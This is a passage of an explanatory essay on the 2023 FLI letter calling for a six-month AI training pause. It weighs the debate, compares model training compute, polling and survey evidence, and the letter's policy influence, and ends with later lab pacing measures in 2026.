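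She also expected a sudden jump in capability after a pause. Chips would keep improving while training was paused, and she assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, labs could immediately train far larger models, and researchers would have much less time to notice and correct mistakes. This is a strong argument against a long pause that ends abruptly. It applies much less to the pause FLI asked for, because six months of progress at the same rate gives only about 15% more computing power per dollar, though labs could also have used the time to buy more chips.

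Most supporters of a pause in AI development who took part in the debate wanted something more durable than FLI had proposed. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with David Manheim, another participant, that the world needed a pause on large training runs under an agreement between countries and international corporations. Such an agreement would avoid Belrose's scenario, in which a few Western countries stop while everyone else continues. Belrose doubted that countries would ever sign one, and feared that a body strong enough to enforce it worldwide could become a permanent tyranny.

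*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, includes a more limited proposal to pause only until a regulator exists and to restrict chip exports to countries that won't cooperate. Its supporters argued that regulation usually does prevent bad things, though it also prevents good ones. As an example, Alexander wrote that America had had no major nuclear accident since it set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, because the commission had stopped anyone from building plants. However, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, which weakens the example.

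No lab tested any of these predictions by pausing in 2023, so later events can't settle whether a pause would have backfired.

### Yudkowsky's refusal to sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2001, thought FLI had asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which Time published on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed. He refused to sign because he thought FLI was "understating the seriousness of the situation". He was less worried about AI that could compete with humans than about what would come after it.

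Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from such runs. The list of signatures therefore omits one of the people in the field who were most worried about AI.

Yudkowsky was right that the request didn't match the fears behind it. If nobody could understand or control these systems, as FLI had written, there was little reason to think six months would fix that. But his own demand only makes sense to someone who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect an apocalypse, so far fewer people would have signed a letter on his terms.

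### A signature that cost nothing

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, attacked the signers themselves at a London technology festival in September 2023. City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as 'anti-humanist'* quotes him mocking the idea that those who agreed to the pause were "the ones who care about humanity". He called a blanket pause "anti-humanist", and according to Business Insider he argued that people would still be travelling by horse and carriage if they had refused to drive until seat belts and crumple zones were invented. Those most worried about AI doubt the assumption behind this comparison, that people will survive the early accidents and learn from them.

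Musk had already made Hoffman's charge easier to believe. In June he told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one, Fortune (2023) reported. Tegmark told Albergotti in September that he had never expected an immediate pause either. His main goal, he said, was to legitimise anxieties that people had been afraid to voice for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". In its FAQ, however, FLI had called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope".

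Tegmark's account partly answers Hoffman's objection. If researchers were afraid of looking foolish, signing was a risk for them, at least until a few hundred respectable colleagues had signed too. The risk was greater for a DeepMind scientist than for a retired teacher, and greater for the first signers than for the thirty-thousandth. But none of them had to stop any work, spend any money or leave a job. Hoffman was right that signing was easy for most people, though they could still have been sincere.

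## What effect did the letter have?

No AI lab announced a pause. Almost six months after FLI released the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead". A lab could have held back without saying so, and the best public check on that is the size of the models that labs later released.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A pause that began on the letter's date, 22 March 2023, would have ended on 22 September at the earliest. Between those dates, nobody published a model that Epoch AI estimates took more compute to train. The closest was Google's PaLM 2, at about a third of GPT-4's compute.

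| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 15 March 2023 | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 10 May 2023 | 7.3 | 0.35 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 6 September 2023 | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| Grok-1 | xAI | 4 November 2023 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 6 November 2023 | 22 | 1.05 |
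| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 22 November 2023 | 10 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 6 December 2023 | 50 | 2.4 |

These are publication dates, and a lab finishes training a model some time before it publishes. In May 2023 Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". It did not say which size of Gemini it meant, but on 6 December it announced the largest, Ultra, and published its test results. At least some of Ultra's training therefore very probably happened before 22 September. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Google was doing the kind of training run that FLI had asked labs to stop. Musk's company could have trained Grok-1 without breaking the terms of the pause, because Grok-1 needed only about a seventh of GPT-4's compute.

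The estimates are rough. In a separate list of the largest models, Epoch AI marks its figures for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Ultra as low-precision. It estimated GPT-4's compute from hardware and training time, and Ultra's partly from hardware and partly from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, almost as large as the gap between Ultra and GPT-4. Some models from those six months, such as Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, have no estimate, and the database can't include models that labs trained and kept secret.

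OpenAI, at least, says it did not start on GPT-5 that spring. Altman told an audience at MIT on 13 April that the company "won't for some time", and Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023) reports that he said in June that training had still not begun. This is consistent with what the letter asked for, but an OpenAI spokesperson had told WIRED the same thing in the week the letter came out, too early for the company to have changed its plans in response. Long gaps were also normal for OpenAI, which had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 without a petition to slow down. Showing that the letter caused this gap would require evidence that OpenAI had planned a larger training run for those months and put it off, and none seems to have come out.

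OpenAI also kept improving its products. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, Altman said at MIT that the company was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" with safety issues that FLI had left out of the letter. Gizmodo's example was a plug-in that let the model browse the internet. Since FLI measured power by training compute, a lab could have kept releasing such additions during a pause.

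Compute has become a weaker measure of a model's capabilities since then. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A limit set at five times GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models.

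### What the polls measured

In the weeks after the letter, more Americans supported a pause than opposed one. The polling company YouGov tried three versions of the question and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own poll in mid-April. One YouGov version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed, which could easily have nudged people towards agreeing. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly explained why others disagreed. It estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

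Rethink Priorities suggests that the more neutral wording may explain the lower support, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Another YouGov version also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause.

Rethink Priorities based its estimate on a survey of 2,444 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its users are not typical Americans, so Rethink Priorities modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It then used the model to predict the answers of each type of person and weighted each prediction by the number of such people in the country. This corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, for instance, but not for any differences between graduates on Prolific and other graduates.

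None of these polls can measure the letter's effect on public opinion. To do that, a pollster would have had to ask the same question before the letter came out, and hardly anyone was asking about a six-month pause before FLI proposed one. Even a poll from early March could not have isolated the letter's effect, because OpenAI released GPT-4 between then and the letter. A change in opinion could have come from GPT-4, the letter or other news about AI.

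The closest thing to a baseline is a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, which found 55% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April, after the letter was published, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour. The two organisations' methods and wording probably account for much of this difference, and for much of a larger one on whether AI will do more good than harm. Only 9% expected more good in Monmouth's poll, against 48% in the later one, even though support for regulation was higher in the later poll. It is hard to believe that Americans became so much more hopeful about AI in three months. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have frightened people.

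A better comparison uses two of Rethink Priorities' own polls, though both came after the letter. In April, about 71% of US adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. In early June, after two more months of alarming headlines and the CAIS statement, the figure was 68%. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no change.

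The June poll is also the source of a misleading figure for the Pause letter. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a University of Sydney doctoral thesis, writes that 59% of 2,407 American respondents supported "the Pause letters". Both numbers match the June poll, in which Rethink Priorities asked about the CAIS statement, not a pause. Johnson uses "Pause letters" for both texts, so the problem is more confusing wording than an invented result, but a reader would naturally think that 59% wanted a pause. Many people could think that extinction from AI deserves attention and still not want labs to stop training models. When Rethink Priorities asked about a pause, 51% supported it.

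### A before-and-after test

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, came closer to measuring influence. In April 2023 it ran a pre-post survey, in which participants said whether AI labs should pause for at least six months, looked at one news item about the dangers of AI, and then answered the same question again. The items included a CNN interview with Russell, a CNBC interview with Marcus, and Yudkowsky's article in Time.

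Existential Risk Observatory reports that, on average, "yes" answers rose from 24% to 39%, and "yes" and "maybe" answers combined rose from 61% to 73%. Support for a government moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly rose from 22% to 35%. Support was highest, at 54%, after the interviews with Russell and Marcus, both signatories of the letter. "Yes" answers fell in the Fox News group. People's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale for CNN and for Yudkowsky's article, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 for the two Fox items.

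The Observatory reports 300 participants in total and 50 in each survey, which implies six groups, but it lists seven news items. With only 50 people in each group, the margin of error on a single percentage is about 14 points either way, so the ranking of the news items means little, and the fall for Fox could come from two or three people changing their minds.

The average rise of 15 points is too big to dismiss as chance, but the Observatory mentions no control group that saw an unrelated item and answered twice. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the news and how much from people guessing what the researchers wanted. A commenter on the survey also pointed out that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory replied, fairly, that its sample was large enough to detect changes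 of this size, but a bigger sample of the same kind of people would be no more representative.

Participants answered straight after seeing the item, so we don't know whether they felt the same a week later. They also saw news coverage, not the letter itself. The survey is decent evidence that a sympathetic interview can persuade people, at least briefly, and some of those interviews might not have happened without the letter. Before seeing the item, only 24% of participants said "yes" to a pause, even though the letter had become world news a few weeks earlier. The Rethink Priorities poll of the same month found 51% support. Much of that gap probably comes from the Observatory's "maybe" option, which 37% chose.

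Later research found few signs that such effects lasted. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found "little strong evidence" that high-profile warnings had made the public more interested in regulating AI. It found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the Pause letter, the CAIS statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches rose only in late August 2025, after news stories about a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

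Search data are a crude measure, because people can support a law without looking it up. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, were arguing that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They had tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk worked worst. The Pause letter only partly fits their argument, since FLI also raised jobs and propaganda in it. Their result is still compatible with the Observatory's, because people may well agree with a warning when they are shown it and then not think about it again.

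### Laws and hearings

FLI has claimed that the letter influenced the EU's AI Act, US congressional hearings, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The letter can't have started the AI Act or UNESCO's work on AI, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that November.

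Officials responded to the letter. On 30 March 2023, UNESCO mentioned it when calling on governments to implement its recommendation without delay. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published their own open letter, which called for a world summit on AI. They agreed with FLI's core message but not with its more alarmist statements. On 16 May, senators asked Altman about the proposed moratorium when he testified in Washington alongside Marcus.

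This is good evidence that the letter got politicians' attention, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they did. UNESCO was promoting a text that predated the letter. Senators had plenty of reason to question the head of OpenAI that spring even without the letter, because ChatGPT was so widely discussed.

The AI Act is the most promising place to look for a concrete effect, because its final version puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and resembles the measure FLI proposed in its FAQ. But the Act doesn't ban training such models, and Epoch AI has identified 33 of them. FLI was also lobbying for the Act directly, so even if the threshold were traced to FLI, it could have come from the institute's policy staff without any influence from the signatories.

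Axios gave the letter more credit than that. Its September 2023 article said that the letter had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and that the debate had deepened public unease. It then listed what followed: voters told pollsters about their concerns, the White House got technology companies to make safety commitments, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules. This independent account fits Tegmark's description of his aim. But Axios had no measurements to support it, and ChatGPT could have caused all the events it listed.

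FLI's leaders were not satisfied with the policies. Aguirre told Axios that the companies' commitments to the White House were "not nearly up to the task", and he hoped the British summit would help slow AI down. Hoffman thought the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need. FLI did not mention this in its claims about the letter's effects.

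### Later calls to slow down

The Pause letter's clearest successor is FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than four times as many signatures as the letter's page shows. FLI ran both campaigns, and Bengio and others signed both. But this isn't evidence that the letter persuaded the statement's new signers, who had seen more than two years of further progress in AI by then.

The connection is looser for the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked the US government for ways to pace AI development. More than 1,200 employees eventually signed it. FLI had also wanted governments to be able to step in, but nobody appears to have traced the employees' letter to the 2023 letter. The same is true of the pause bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Polls on the bill can measure support for a pause but, like the 2023 polls, can't show where that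 support came from.

In November 2026 a leading lab delayed a training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his reasons. Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

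This partly resembles what FLI asked for, because a company put off training a more powerful model for safety reasons and said so publicly. But only one company did so, for about a quarter as long as FLI had asked. Amodei had not signed the Pause letter and still rejects its central demand, calling a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, who works on AI forecasts and wants an international slowdown, thought the delay was a step in the right direction but far too small. His group estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

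That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to FLI's original idea. Labs would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Kaplan, Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when a lab finds better algorithms or data, so a lab could not get around the limit just by training more efficiently, as it could with a limit on compute. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Neither Pachocki's proposal nor Anthropic's delay has a known link to the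 2023 letter, and both companies had newer reasons for caution because of the models they were building.
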